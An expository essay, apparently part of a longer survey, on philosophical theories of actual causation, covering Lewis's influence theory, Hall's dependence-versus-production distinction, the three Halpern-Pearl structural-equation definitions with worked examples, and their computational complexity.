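The soldiers' action varies with the major's order but not with the sergeant's. The same test picks out Merlin's spell as the cause. If he had cast a spell to turn a king into a kangaroo instead, that would have happened at midnight, whereas a different spell from Morgana would have changed nothing.

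Lewis still needed chains of influence, because one event can influence a second and the second a third without the first influencing the third. He illustrates this with a case from Harry Frankfurt's work on moral responsibility. A neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way. She reads his brain, sees that he will do what she wants without her help, and does nothing. If she had seen anything else, she would have controlled his brain to make him do it. Jones would therefore have behaved the same way whatever his initial brain state, so that state does not influence what he does.

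Lewis finds a middle link between Jones's initial brain state and his behaviour, just after the neuroscientist has read his brain. This link is the combination of Jones's brain state at that time and her decision not to intervene. His initial state influences the combination. The combination influences his behaviour, because with a different brain state and no intervention he would have done something else.

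### How far is too far?

Billy's throw has more influence than these tests suggest. If he had thrown 0.7 seconds earlier, his rock would have arrived first and the bottle would have shattered at t = 0.8. Likewise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if the sergeant had shouted a different order before the major spoke, the soldiers would have obeyed the sergeant.

Lewis replies in a note that when we compare Billy's throw with Suzy's, we should set such alterations aside as too distant. He gives no measure of distance, but hopes that the vagueness of "not too distant" matches the vagueness of our ordinary idea of a cause.

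In the example with times, the reply works if we consider only changes of less than half a second, which still leaves plenty of changes to Suzy's throw. But if Billy had thrown a hundredth of a second after Suzy, the limit would have to be a hundredth of a second. The right limit is always the point at which Billy's rock would overtake hers and break the bottle. If we have to know this before we can set the limit, the definition assumes the answer it is supposed to give, and our verdict about Suzy and Billy is also not vague.

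An objection from Simon Keller makes it harder to rely on a narrow range. Suppose the soldiers are not perfectly obedient, and the sergeant is better placed than the major to see danger coming. Both officers order a retreat. The soldiers fall back because they take the sergeant's order as a sign of danger. With any other order from him, they would not have suspected danger, but would still have retreated on the major's order. The sergeant's order seems to be the cause, although changing it would have made no difference to the retreat.

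Lewis answers that we can hold fixed the soldiers' thought that this is one of those rare times when it is best to obey the sergeant. If the sergeant had shouted "Take cover!" and they had still thought this, they would have taken cover. Lewis admits that a different order would not have prompted the thought, but says his definition was never limited to the alterations closest to actuality. He therefore includes a combination that would not have arisen here, while excluding an earlier throw by Billy, which could easily have happened.

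The vagueness seems to help in one kind of case. A fielder catches a ball in front of a high, thick wall, and behind the wall is a window. People hesitate over whether his catch kept the window from breaking. Lewis traces the hesitation to doubt about whether to consider far-fetched alterations in which the ball goes over or through the wall. The catch is a cause only if we consider them, because only then does the absence of the ball behind the fielder influence the window. This is a good account of why people are unsure about the fielder, but it doesn't help with Suzy and Billy, because people are sure about that case.

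### Too many causes and too few

Even with a suitable limit on distance, defining causation as influence counts too many things as causes. Jonathan Bennett described a forest that would have caught fire in January if it had not rained in December, but because of the rain caught fire in February. The rain influenced when, where and how fast the forest burned, so by Lewis's definition it was a cause of the fire. Bennett thought that, by common sense, the rain caused only the delay and not the fire.

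Lewis accepted that whatever delays an event is among its causes. He thought we resist this in the forest example because the rain also prevented an earlier fire, and we wrongly suppose that what prevents something cannot also cause it. He likewise counted the doctors who treated Ned Kelly's wounds, so that he would live long enough to hang, as joint causes of his actual death, along with the judge and the hangman. This is hard to accept, since the doctors kept Kelly alive. Maslen's contrasts, which separated the purple flame from the second fire, seem to describe the forest fire better. The rain caused the fire to happen in February rather than January, but did not cause there to be a fire rather than none.

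Collins and Igal Kvart argued that the theory produces a great many spurious causes of this kind. Collins considered Lewis's own poison example a counterexample. What the victim ate influenced when and how he died, so the theory has the same fault that Lewis had found in fragile events. A distant planet may have too little influence to be worth mentioning, but a meal that makes a death much slower and more painful has a good deal of influence.

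Other examples suggest that an event can be a cause without any influence. In one that Collins takes from Jacob Rosen, Merlin can cast only the prince-to-frog spell, and only at noon. If he doesn't cast it, Morgana's identical spell turns the prince into a frog anyway, so what happens at midnight no longer varies with anything Merlin might have done. But his spell was the first that day, so by Schaffer's law it still caused the change. If so, Lewis's solution to trumping depends on a detail of the original story, the range of spells Merlin could have cast.

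In Schaffer's variation on this case, Morgana has many spells and times to choose from but watches in silence as Merlin prepares his only spell. She could have changed what happened at midnight in many ways, so her watching influences it, but Schaffer denies that her watching is a cause. Collins finds this case less convincing, because Morgana may have caused the result by omission. Noordhof's *In defence of influence?* also defends Lewis, and calls Schaffer's discussion ingenious but "defective in important places".

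Cases with ordinary rocks can raise the same problem if the backup would have had exactly the same effect at exactly the same time. According to Collins, Michael Strevens published such counterexamples in 2003, and Stephen Yablo devised one that he called the "Smart Rock". Bernstein credits Strevens with the same point about trumping, where the effect can stay the same however its apparent cause varies. Lewis's use of chains also fails if the backup would make up for a change at any stage of the main process. No stage then influences the effect, so there is no middle link like the one Lewis found in the case of Jones.

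Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, argues that a counterexample from Hall to Lewis's influence theory is more plausible than Schaffer's, because the theory cannot deal with Hall's case by finding influence step by step.

### Hall's two concepts

Lewis gave up the idea that causation is intrinsic, while Hall kept it for only one of the two relations that he thinks we call causation. He separated the two because of a case of double prevention, in which one event prevents something that would have prevented the effect.

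An enemy fighter is about to shoot down a bomber on its way to a target. An escort pilot shoots down the fighter first, and the bomber destroys the target. Without the escort pilot's shot there would have been no bombing, so the bombing depends on the shot. But no process runs from the shot to the target. The fighter's wreck falls to the ground, and the bomber carries on as it would have if no enemy had appeared.

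Whether the bombing depends on the escort pilot's shot can also change without any change in what the pilots and the bomber do. If the enemy fighter had been about to receive an order to return to base, the bombing would not have depended on the shot. The dependence is therefore not intrinsic, and in double prevention there is often no chain of events to duplicate. For both reasons, Lewis saw double prevention as another reason to abandon quasi-dependence.

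Collins explains why Hall could not simply combine the two ideas. Suppose that dependence is always enough for causation. Then the escort pilot's shot is a cause when nobody is about to recall the enemy fighter. If causation is also intrinsic, the shot must still be a cause when someone is, because the events leading to the bombing are the same. But in that case the bomber was never in danger. Hall's way out is to say that the word "cause" covers two relations:

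- Dependence is the relation that the but-for test picks out. It includes double prevention and omissions.
- Production holds when the cause brings about the effect through a process, and it is intrinsic. Suzy's throw produces the shattering, although the shattering does not depend on it.

Hall thinks we have production in mind when we judge that causation is transitive. That suggests an explanation of the case of the hiker and the boulder. The boulder produced her ducking, but her survival only depended on her ducking, which prevented a collision that would have prevented her survival. The two steps involve different relations, so transitivity gives us no reason to conclude that the boulder caused her survival.

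To identify production, Hall uses a more careful version of quasi-dependence. He starts with an event together with all its causes back to some earlier time. Any structure of events that matches this one in relevant respects, under the same laws, has the same causal relations. Collins uses a voting example to show why the structure must include all the causes. A light goes on when a machine receives two matching votes. If Suzy and Billy vote yes and Biff abstains, Suzy's vote helps cause the light to go on. If Suzy votes yes while Billy and Biff vote no, she presses the same button and the light still goes on, but the two no votes cause this and her vote does not.

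We still need to know what makes the simple, backup-free process causal. Lewis had used dependence for this, but Hall can't, since dependence is not intrinsic. He instead suggests a version of the regularity theory, the kind of theory Lewis set out to replace in 1973.

Lewis was not persuaded that there are two concepts. Collins repeats Lewis's example of the emergency cord on a train. Vacuum brakes work by production and air brakes by double prevention, but a passenger who doesn't know which kind the train has still knows that pulling the cord can cause it to stop. Schaffer observed that the trigger of a gun typically works by double prevention, and nobody concludes that pulling it can't cause the gun to fire. Hall could reply that one word may cover two relations even when speakers don't know which of them holds. But the examples show that the difference doesn't matter for many everyday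 purposes.

Preemption also causes trouble for the division between dependence and production. Suppose that a second escort pilot would have shot down the enemy fighter if the first had missed. Lewis quotes Hall's verdict that the first pilot's shot is still a cause of the bombing, because the second pilot "plays no active role". But the bombing no longer depends on the first pilot's shot, and the shot doesn't produce it either, so explaining Hall's verdict requires more than simple dependence and production. Intuitions about such cases are not firm. In a similar story about a broken window, Suzy trips Billy as he runs to catch a ball, while Biff stands ready to shove him aside, and Collins takes it for granted that her tripping him is not a cause.

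## Structural equations and the three Halpern-Pearl definitions, 2000 to 2015

Hall's verdict about the two escort pilots makes sense if we also hold fixed that the second pilot never fired. If we then remove the first pilot's shot, the enemy shoots down the bomber and the target survives.

From about 2000, Hitchcock, Pearl and Halpern turned this idea into exact definitions. In each, we hold certain facts fixed and then apply the but-for test. In a forerunner, quasi-dependence, Lewis removed the backup by considering a different case, whereas in the newer definitions we intervene on a model of the actual case.

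It is hard to say which facts we may hold fixed. Stephen Yablo, who worked on a similar idea, showed that without any restriction every actual event would count as a cause of every other. Suppose Suzy threw her rock and it rained in Paris that day. It is then true that Suzy threw if and only if it rained in Paris. If we hold that fact fixed and take away her throw, the rain disappears too. Yablo required the facts to be natural, but Halpern and Pearl thought this left too much to subjective judgement. In their framework we can only set variables to particular values, so we cannot hold fixed a statement that links two of them.

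That restriction is not enough. In the example of the two fires, the burning of the house depends on fire A if we suppose that fire B never started, or that firefighters reached the house after fire A arrived but before fire B did. But it also depends on fire B if we suppose that fire A never started, even though fire B was not a cause. Halpern and Pearl call such suppositions contingencies. They wanted to allow only those that don't interfere with the process that actually produced the effect.

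### Active routes

Hitchcock published one of the first structural-equation definitions of causation in 2001. In Halpern's restatement, a path from X to Y is a sequence of variables that starts with X and ends with Y, where the equation for each variable after the first depends on the variable before it. A path is an active route if changing X still changes Y when every variable off the path is held at its actual value. X's actual value is a cause of Y's actual value if there is at least one active route from X to Y.

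In the bottle model, one path runs from Suzy's throw (ST) through her rock's hitting the bottle (SH) to the shattering (BS). The variables off this path are Billy's throw (BT), which is actually 1, and his rock's hitting the intact bottle (BH), which is actually 0. Without Suzy's throw, we get:

- ST = 0, by intervention
- SH = ST = 0
- BH = 0, its actual value
- BS = SH ∨ BH = 0

The path is an active route, so Suzy's throw is a cause. The only path from Billy's throw runs through BH to BS. When we hold ST and SH at 1, the bottle shatters whether or not Billy throws, so his throw is not a cause.

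Testing one path at a time can miss obvious causes. Suppose Suzy is alone and throws two rocks with one hand, and each hits the bottle hard enough to break it. Her throw passes the but-for test. But to test the path through the first rock, we have to hold the second rock's hit at 1, so the bottle shatters even without her throw. The same is true of the path through the second rock. Neither path is an active route, so under this definition her throw is not a cause. Halpern gives the equations for this kind of case and sees no obvious way to repair the definition while still holding variables only at their actual values.

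Under the definition, neither throw is a cause either when Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle at the same time. BS = ST ∨ BT, so changing ST makes no difference to BS while BT is 1, and changing BT makes no difference while ST is 1. Hitchcock therefore proposed a weaker version, in which variables off the path may take other values within what he called their redundancy range. Hall later used a condition of this kind in a definition he called the H-account, where the new values must leave every variable on the path at its actual value. If we set BT to 0, Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle, so BS stays at 1 and the change is allowed. The shattering then depends on Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause, and Billy's throw is a cause for the same reason.

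Hall's condition still excludes Billy's throw as a cause when Suzy's rock arrives first. To make the shattering depend on his throw, we would have to stop her rock from hitting. But then BH, which represents whether Billy's rock hits, would change from 0 to 1, and the condition doesn't allow this because BH is on the path from his throw to the shattering.

But the condition is too strict for another case. Two people vote for a measure that needs only one vote, and a machine counts the votes. Let M = V₁ + V₂ be the count, and let the measure pass if M is at least 1. To show that the first vote was a cause, we have to set the second to 0. That changes M from 2 to 1, and M is on the path from the first vote to the outcome, so neither vote is a cause under the H-account. Halpern concludes that a change off the path may change the steps in between, as long as it doesn't change the outcome.

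### The three definitions

Halpern and Pearl's 2001 definition divides the endogenous variables into two groups. Z contains the suspected cause and the variables that carry its influence to the effect. W contains the rest, which the definition allows us to set to values they did not actually have.

Let φ be the effect, and let X be one or more variables whose actual values are x. The expression [X ← x′]φ means that φ would be true if we set X to x′. According to the original definition, X = x is an actual cause of φ if and only if it meets these conditions:

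- AC1: X = x and φ are both true in the actual case. A cause must have happened, and so must its effect.
- AC2: There is a division of the endogenous variables into Z and W, with X in Z, and there are settings x′ for X and w for W, such that both (a) and (b) hold.
- AC2(a): [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. Under the contingency W = w, changing X removes the effect.
- AC2(b): [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z\*]φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z\* stands for the actual values of those variables. Under the same contingency, if X keeps its actual value, the effect still happens, even if we also return any of the variables in Z to their actual values.
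- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller set of the same variables satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC2(a) is the but-for test under a contingency. AC2(b) rules out contingencies that disrupt the process we are asking about. Without AC3, if dropping a lit match caused a fire, then dropping the match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

The updated definition of 2005 keeps everything except AC2(b), which becomes stricter:

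- AC2(b), updated: [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z\*]φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z. The effect must still happen even if we make only some of the changes in the contingency and leave the other variables in W alone.

In the same paper, Halpern and Pearl let the modeller rule out far-fetched combinations of values, an early form of the normality conditions that Halpern and Hitchcock later developed.

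Halpern's modified definition of 2015 keeps AC1 and AC3 but replaces the whole of AC2:

- AC2, modified: There is a set W of endogenous variables, whose actual values are w\*, and a setting x′ for X, such that [X ← x′, W ← w\*]¬φ. If we hold the variables in W at their actual values, changing X removes the effect.

The modified definition has no part (b), because if X and W all have their actual values, then the rest of the model does too, and the effect happens. Halpern made the change because when we argue that Suzy broke the bottle, we point to what actually happened, which is that her rock hit it and Billy's didn't.

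The modified definition is similar to Hitchcock's active-route definition, but we may choose which variables to hold fixed. When Suzy throws two rocks at once, we can choose to hold no variables fixed, and her throw is a cause because it passes the but-for test.

The definitions also differ in how often a cause consists of several events. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz, and independently Mark Hopkins, proved that a cause under the original definition is always a single event. Halpern and Pearl claimed the same for the updated definition, but *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* showed that they were wrong. Joint causes are common under the modified definition. Halpern calls each event in a joint cause "part of a cause", and thinks that what we ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in this sense.

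### Suzy and Billy under each definition

Under the modified definition, Suzy's throw is a cause by the same calculation as before. We let W contain only BH and hold it at its actual value of 0. If Suzy doesn't throw, neither rock hits the bottle, so it stays whole. Billy's throw is not a cause, because SH is actually 1 and Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle if we change only his throw, whichever variables we hold at their actual values.

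We could use BH = 0 as the contingency in the original and updated definitions too, but Halpern and Pearl let W contain only BT and set BT to 0. If neither Suzy nor Billy throws, the bottle stays whole, which satisfies AC2(a). If Suzy throws and Billy doesn't, the bottle shatters. It still shatters if we hold SH, BH or both at their actual values (SH = 1 and BH = 0), or if we let Billy throw. Suzy's throw therefore satisfies both versions of AC2(b).

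The obvious way to make Billy's throw a cause is to set ST to 0. Without either throw the bottle stays whole, so AC2(a) holds. But AC2(b) requires the bottle to shatter when he throws and she doesn't, even if we return BH to its actual value of 0:

- ST = 0, by the contingency
- BT = 1, its actual value
- SH = ST = 0
- BH = 0, its actual value
- BS = SH ∨ BH = 0

The bottle stays whole, so AC2(b) fails. No other contingency works either. If BH is in W, Billy's throw can't affect the bottle. If BH is in Z, AC2(a) requires a contingency in which Suzy's rock misses, and the bottle then stays whole once we return BH to 0. The fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle therefore determines the result under both definitions, ruling out his throw as a cause through AC2(b) in the original and making Suzy's throw a cause in the modified one.

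Suzy's throw also counts as a cause in the model that has variables for each moment and equations that don't depend on who threw. If we hold fixed that no rock hits the bottle at moment 2, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw at moment 1.

Halpern and Pearl also point out that Suzy's throw can cause an effect without changing when or how it happens. Suppose Joe is disappointed on Tuesday night because the bottle is broken and he can't drink his favourite cocktail from it. He would have been disappointed at the same time and in the same way if Billy had broken it. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, Suzy's throw is still a cause of Joe's disappointment. This is an advantage over Paul's proposal about timing, and over Lewis's influence theory, which had trouble when a backup would have had exactly the same effect.

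The definitions also give Hall's verdict about the first escort pilot, since we can hold fixed that the second didn't fire. But Collins's story, in which Suzy trips Billy while Biff stands ready to shove him aside, has the same structure. If the model includes a variable for Biff's shove, we can hold fixed that Biff didn't shove Billy, and then Suzy's tripping him is a cause of the outcome, contrary to what Collins took for granted.

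### Preemption without transitivity

Lewis handled the case of the two assassins by building a chain of dependence from A's shot to the dictator's death, which committed him to treating causation as transitive. The Halpern-Pearl definitions don't need a chain, because the death depends on A's shot once we hold fixed that B didn't fire.

This requires a variable for B's shot. Without it, the assassin example has the same equations as the boulder and hiker example, and neither A's shot nor the boulder's coming loose is a cause.

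Halpern and Pearl use another of Hall's stories to show that causation isn't transitive on their definition. Billy is in hospital, and a doctor gives him medicine on Monday. If Monday's doctor had forgotten, Tuesday's doctor would have given it to him. One dose cures him, but two would kill him. Monday's dose causes Tuesday's doctor not to give him another, and the absence of a second dose causes him to be alive on Wednesday. But Monday's dose doesn't cause him to be alive, because without it he could not have received the two doses that would kill him, whatever Tuesday's doctor did.

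Monday's dose is a cause of Billy's being well on both Tuesday and Wednesday mornings, but not of his being alive. A cause of a specific outcome is therefore not always a cause of a more general outcome that follows from it. Halpern and Pearl treat Bennett's forest fire in the same way. The rain is a cause of there being a fire in the later month, but not of there being a fire at all.

They think Lewis overlooked this when he used the contest between Black and Red to defend transitivity. Black's move caused Red to win in one way rather than another, and Lewis inferred that it caused Red to win. That inference seems mistaken, since the same reasoning would make the rain a cause of there being a forest fire at all.

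### The gun that nobody fired

Hopkins and Pearl found the counterexample that led to the updated definition. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. Using A for A's loading, B for B's shooting, C for C's shooting and D for the death, the equation is:

D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C

A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does, so A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 and D = 1. C's shot killed the prisoner. A's loading of B's gun didn't contribute to the death, because nobody fired that gun.

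Under the original definition, however, A's loading is a cause. Let W contain B and C, and take the contingency in which B shoots and C doesn't:

- With A = 0, B = 1 and C = 0, D = (0 ∧ 1) ∨ 0 = 0, so AC2(a) holds.
- With A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, D = (1 ∧ 1) ∨ 0 = 1, so AC2(b) holds.

The contingency removes the real cause of death and adds a shot that never happened, which connects A's loading to the death through a process that did not exist in the actual case.

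The updated AC2(b) also requires the prisoner to die if we make only some of these changes. If we stop C from shooting but leave B as he was, we get A = 1, B = 0 and C = 0, so D = (1 ∧ 0) ∨ 0 = 0. The condition fails because the prisoner lives. No other contingency would help, since A's loading affects the outcome only if B shoots and C doesn't.

The modified definition needs no extra condition here. Under it, we can't suppose that B shot, because he didn't, and A's loading makes no difference whatever else we hold fixed.

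### Idle switches and losing voters

Allowing contingencies that didn't happen continued to cause problems after 2005. In an example from Brad Weslake, a lamp has three switches, each set to −1, 0 or 1. The lamp is on if at least two switches are in the same position. Switch A is at 1, while B and C are at −1. The lamp is on because B and C match, so A's position seems irrelevant.

The original and updated definitions nevertheless count A's position as a cause. If we move B to 1, the lamp is on when A is at 1 and off when A is at 0. With A at 1, the lamp stays on if we return B to −1, since B then matches C, so the stricter AC2(b) doesn't rule out A's position. The modified definition doesn't allow us to move B when testing A, so it counts only B's and C's positions as causes, since each passes the but-for test.

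In Jonathan Livengood's example, one candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. Under the original and updated definitions, all 17 of the winner's voters are causes of the victory and the other two voters are not. But if there is also a third candidate, who gets no votes, the two dissenting voters become causes of the victory they voted against. If eight of the winner's voters had instead chosen the third candidate, the count would have been 9 to 2 to 8. The victory would then have depended on each dissenter's vote, because one dissenter switching to the third candidate would have created a tie at 9.

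Under the modified definition, the dissenters are never causes or parts of causes. Any eight of the winner's voters are a joint cause, because the runner-up would have won if all eight had switched their votes.

The modified definition can also be too narrow. In an example from Glymour and colleagues, five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first disagrees, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority wins. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so they all go.

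Under the original and updated definitions, all five votes are causes, including the three against going. Under the modified definition, only the first person's vote is a cause. The second person's vote isn't, because if they had voted to stay, the last four would have agreed, and the first person's vote to go would have decided the outcome. Halpern's intuition is that the first two votes are both causes, and he gets that result by adding variables for which rule settled the vote. We can then hold fixed that the second rule didn't apply. With that fixed, if the second person had voted to stay, the majority would have kept everyone at the campfire.

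### Two rocks at once

When both rocks hit at the same time, the bottle shatters if either Suzy or Billy throws (BS = ST ∨ BT). The original and updated definitions make each throw a cause, because they allow us to suppose that the other throw didn't happen, and the shattering then depends on the remaining throw. The modified definition allows us to hold variables fixed only at their actual values. Both throws did happen, so neither is a cause by itself. If neither had thrown, the bottle would have stayed whole, so the two throws together are a cause and each is part of it.

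Halpern sees this as an advantage because the modified definition distinguishes cases where either throw was enough to break the bottle from cases where both were needed. If the bottle could survive one rock but not two, each throw would pass the but-for test and be a cause on its own. The other definitions call each throw a cause in both cases. Halpern also proved that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the original and updated ones. The reverse is not true, as the position of switch A shows.

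The choice of definition could matter in court. Suppose one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes at least 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a cause under all three definitions. If 50 kilograms is enough, each is a cause under the original and updated definitions, but only part of a joint cause under the modified one.

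If 80 kilograms are needed, the larger polluter is a cause under all three definitions. The smaller one is not a cause under the modified definition, and it is a cause under the original and updated definitions only if the larger polluter could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms. Halpern notes that the smaller company would typically count as a contributing cause in law. It is hard to see why its status should depend on amounts that the other company never dumped.

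A modeller can turn parts of a cause into full causes by adding detail. For the bottle, we could add one variable for "only Suzy's rock hits", one for "only Billy's rock hits" and one for "both rocks hit", and let the bottle shatter if any of them is 1. Both rocks hit, so the first two variables are 0. If we hold those two at 0 and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause by itself, and so is Billy's. Halpern defends this result by arguing that including such variables shows that we care how the effect came about.

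The defence is less convincing if we add only the variable for "only Billy's rock hits", which I will call BO:

- BO = BT ∧ ¬ST
- BS = ST ∨ BO

Holding BO at its actual value of 0 makes Suzy's throw a cause, but Billy's throw is now neither a cause nor part of one under any of the three definitions. Halpern accepts the parallel result for a forest fire that lightning and a match started together. He argues that, under such a model, we should care only about whether the fire was due to the lightning.

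But these equations are true of two rocks that hit at the same moment, and they have the same form as those for the story in which Suzy's rock arrives first. When the rocks hit together, Billy's does as much to break the bottle as Suzy's, and leaving a variable out of the model should not change that.

### The major, the sergeant and an extra variable

The verdict on trumping also depends on the variables. In Halpern and Pearl's simplest model of the officers, each officer can order an advance (1), order a retreat (−1) or stay silent (0). Let M be the major's order, S the sergeant's order and A what the soldiers do:

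A = M if M ≠ 0, and otherwise A = S

A major and a sergeant both order their soldiers to advance. If the major were silent, the soldiers' action would depend on the sergeant's order, so the original and updated definitions count both orders as causes. Halpern and Pearl are content with this result because they don't fully share Schaffer's and Lewis's intuition that only the major's order is a cause.

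To get that verdict, they add a variable SE for the sergeant's "effective" order. SE equals S if the major is silent and 0 if he gives an order, and the soldiers follow SE when the major is silent. Suppose again that the major is silent. AC2(b) requires the soldiers to advance on the sergeant's order even if we set SE back to its actual value, 0. But then they do nothing, so the sergeant's order is no longer a cause.

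Halpern's 2015 paper has no example of trumping, but its modified definition is easy to apply to one. The result depends on which orders the major could have given. If he could have ordered a retreat, the advance depends on his order in the ordinary but-for sense, and only his order is a cause. If he could only have ordered an advance or stayed silent, the advance doesn't depend on either order alone.

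| Model of the officers | Original and updated definitions | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| Each officer orders an advance or stays silent. | Each order is a cause. | The two orders are a joint cause. |
| Each officer may also order a retreat. | Each order is a cause. | Only the major's order is a cause. |
| The model includes the sergeant's effective order. | Only the major's order is a cause. | Only the major's order is a cause. |

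Halpern and Pearl deny adjusting the model to get the answer they want. They think the story leaves open how the soldiers decide what to do, and that each model specifies this differently. The soldiers might even check first whether the orders conflict and, if not, listen only to the sergeant because he speaks more clearly, in which case his order would be the cause.

This is a reasonable answer for real soldiers, but it avoids the case that Schaffer had in mind. In the model with SE, the major's order cuts off the process that the sergeant's order began, so the case is ordinary preemption rather than trumping. Halpern and Pearl reply that they can't discuss trumping without saying how it works.

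For the two wizards, Halpern and Pearl add a variable for each spell that represents whether it is effective, and Morgana's is effective only if Merlin's is not. The equations are then like those for the bottle, and Merlin's spell is the only cause. This works even if Merlin could cast only one spell, a case that was a problem for Lewis's influence theory. But Schaffer stipulated that nothing happens between the casting and midnight. We can see whether a rock hits a bottle, but it is hard to say what it means for Morgana's spell to be ineffective, except that it did not cause the prince to change. Halpern and Pearl refused to settle the bottle case with a variable for whose rock shattered it, and the variables for effective spells seem little better.

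### How hard the definitions are to apply

Checking the bottle by hand is easy, but Halpern and Pearl also had computers in mind, for instance in diagnosis, where a program must find the cause of a fault. With 20 variables that we might put into W, there are already more than a million sets to consider. Halpern's 2015 paper compares how hard it is, in the worst case, to decide whether X = x is a cause:

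| Definition | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Original | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Updated | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified | D₁ᴾ-complete |
| Modified, for a cause that is a single event | NP-complete |

A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that we can check in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. For a single event under the modified definition, the evidence is a choice of W and a new value for X. We put these into the equations, solve them once and see whether the effect disappears.

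If the suspected cause is a set of events, we must also check that no smaller set would do. If the answer is "no", a smaller set that works is evidence we can check quickly. Problems whose "no" answers have such evidence form the class co-NP. D₁ᴾ contains problems that combine an NP condition with a co-NP condition.

The original definition is harder because, once we have found a contingency, AC2(b) also requires the effect to still hold for every subset of Z, and checking all the subsets is itself a hard problem. Σ₂ᴾ contains the problems that would be in NP if we could get the answer to any NP question in one step. The updated definition is harder still, since its causes may be sets of events and we have to check that they are minimal. D₂ᴾ is the counterpart of D₁ᴾ at the level of Σ₂ᴾ.

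The modified definition is therefore easier to apply, by one level of this hierarchy. But no known method solves every NP-complete problem quickly, so even this definition may be impractical for some large models.

### Starting from causal knowledge

Lewis wanted to explain causation in terms of events, laws and the similarity of possible worlds. Halpern and Pearl aim instead to identify the causes of particular events, using equations that already contain general causal knowledge. They argue that their method isn't circular, because knowing that lightning can start forest fires, for example, doesn't settle what caused a particular fire.

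Someone with Lewis's aim could try to use the same definitions. Halpern and Pearl note that we can intervene on a variable, solve the equations, and treat the solution as the closest possible world where the variable has its new value. The equations would then summarise counterfactuals, and similarity between worlds would explain them. But we would still have to explain, without mentioning causes, why SH depends on ST and not the other way round.

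Lewis offered an explanation of why later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Gretta, who cracks an egg at eight o'clock. By two minutes past eight, this has left many traces, including the egg in the pan, the shell in the bin, the raw egg on her fingers and her memory of cracking it. A world with the same past but no cracking needs only one small violation of the laws of nature, just before eight, while a world with the same future but no cracking needs a separate violation for each trace. On Lewis's account, the first world is closer to ours, so the later events depend on the cracking and the earlier ones don't. Several philosophers have criticised this explanation. If it fails, the direction of the equations is itself an unexplained causal fact, and the definitions can't reduce causation to anything else.

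The choice between these aims affects which counterexamples matter. Anyone who wants a reduction must object to variables such as the effectiveness of a spell, because these seem to include the causal fact that the definition should explain. Anyone with that aim must also worry when changing the variables changes the verdict, since whether Billy's throw broke the bottle should not depend on how somebody describes it.

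Halpern and Pearl accept that their verdicts depend on the model. They compare disputes over the right model to arguments in court, and say that the choice of model is ultimately subjective. They regard the two verdicts about the officers as answers to different questions.

A wrong verdict from a model that everyone accepts is a problem on either view. In the unfired gun counterexample, nobody disputed the equation for the prisoner's death, and Halpern and Pearl changed their definition. When the model is open to dispute, they can attribute a wrong verdict to the model rather than to their definition. They admit that they have no general theory of which variables a model should include.

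## Same equations, different verdicts: normality and the choice of variables, 2004 to 2017

The lack of a theory about which variables to include became harder to ignore when philosophers found structural isomorphs, which are pairs of stories whose models have the same form. A definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must give both stories the same verdict, so if people judge them differently, the definition gets one of them wrong. The stories of A's shot and the boulder coming loose are one such pair, if we leave B's shot out of the assassins' model.

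### An antidote to no poison

The best-known example goes back to Eric Hiddleston in 2005. An assassin plans to poison a victim's coffee but changes his mind. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee that would have neutralised the poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused the survival, because there was no poison in the coffee.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, give this story three variables. Let A = 1 if the assassin does not add poison, B = 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and VS = 1 if the victim survives. The equation is the first one below, and the second is the equation for two rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment:

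- VS = A ∨ B
- BS = ST ∨ BT

The two sets of equations differ only in their letters, and every variable is 1 in both stories. The antidote has the same place in its model as Billy's throw has in the other. The original and updated Halpern-Pearl definitions count Billy's throw as a cause, so they must also count the antidote as one, because survival would depend on it if the assassin had added poison. The modified definition makes the antidote part of a joint cause, together with the assassin's restraint, which is hardly better.

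McDonald describes the resulting dilemma in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*. Either we are wrong to think that the two stories differ causally, or the model is unsuitable for at least one of them, even though everything it implies about what would have happened is true. She grants that intuitions about two simultaneous rocks are not very vivid. Under Hitchcock's first definition, neither throw was a cause by itself. Anyone who accepted this could say the same of the antidote, and would then have no conflict to explain.

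### The trainee and the railway switch

A second pair of stories, which philosophers often compare, doesn't depend on intuitions about overdetermination. Beckers (2026) describes both in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*. In Hitchcock's, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. In Hall's, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, and the train reaches the station just as it would have on the left-hand track.

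| Variable | Early preemption | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| C | The trainee shoots. | The engineer flips the switch. |
| A | The supervisor is ready to shoot. | (none) |
| D | D = C: the trainee's bullet hits. | D = C: the train takes the right-hand track. |
| B | B = ¬C ∧ A: the supervisor shoots. | B = ¬C: the train takes the left-hand track. |
| E | E = D ∨ B: the victim dies. | E = D ∨ B: the train arrives. |

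In both stories C, D and E are 1 and B is 0, and in the first A is also 1. Most people think that the trainee's shot caused the death, but that flipping the switch didn't cause the train to arrive. To apply the modified definition, hold B at its actual value and change C:

- C = 0, by intervention
- D = C = 0
- B = 0, its actual value
- E = D ∨ B = 0

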